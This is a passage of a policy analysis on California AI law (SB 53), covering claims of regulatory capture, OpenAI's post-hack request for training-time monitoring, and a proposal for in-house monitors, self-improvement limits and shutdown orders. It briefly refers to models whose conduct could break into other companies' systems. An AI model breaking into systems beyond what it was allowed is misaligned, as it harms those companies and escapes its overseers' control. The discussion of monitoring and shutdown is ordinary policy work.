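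Others fear that the largest developers will shape the rules to suit themselves. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a statement, signed by people who rarely agree about AI, that accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Experts' career moves add to the concern. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the Californian office that receives incident reports. Still, the laws' main burdens fall on the largest companies, which counts against the idea that the laws protect them from competition. The amendments suggest a different sort of capture, in which the industry accepts a law after legislators have made it cheap to break.

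Anthropic supported SB 53, while two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Anthropic already published a safety policy and reports on its models, so the law required little new from it and put similar duties on its competitors. Its support was useful to the bill, but it is weak evidence about whether the company would accept a law that stopped it from doing something profitable.

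In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI had opposed the law, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047, a stricter predecessor that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break into other companies' systems. This would fill a gap in the law and require competitors to take precautions that OpenAI had to take anyway after the attack.

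A November 2026 proposal would test both companies harder. Hashim and colleagues report that a study commissioned by Newsom recommended letting California limit how far AI may improve itself, place independent monitors inside developers and order emergency shutdowns. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the proposal with the legislature from January. A developer would have to obey a shutdown order whatever its own framework said, even if it rewrote the framework.
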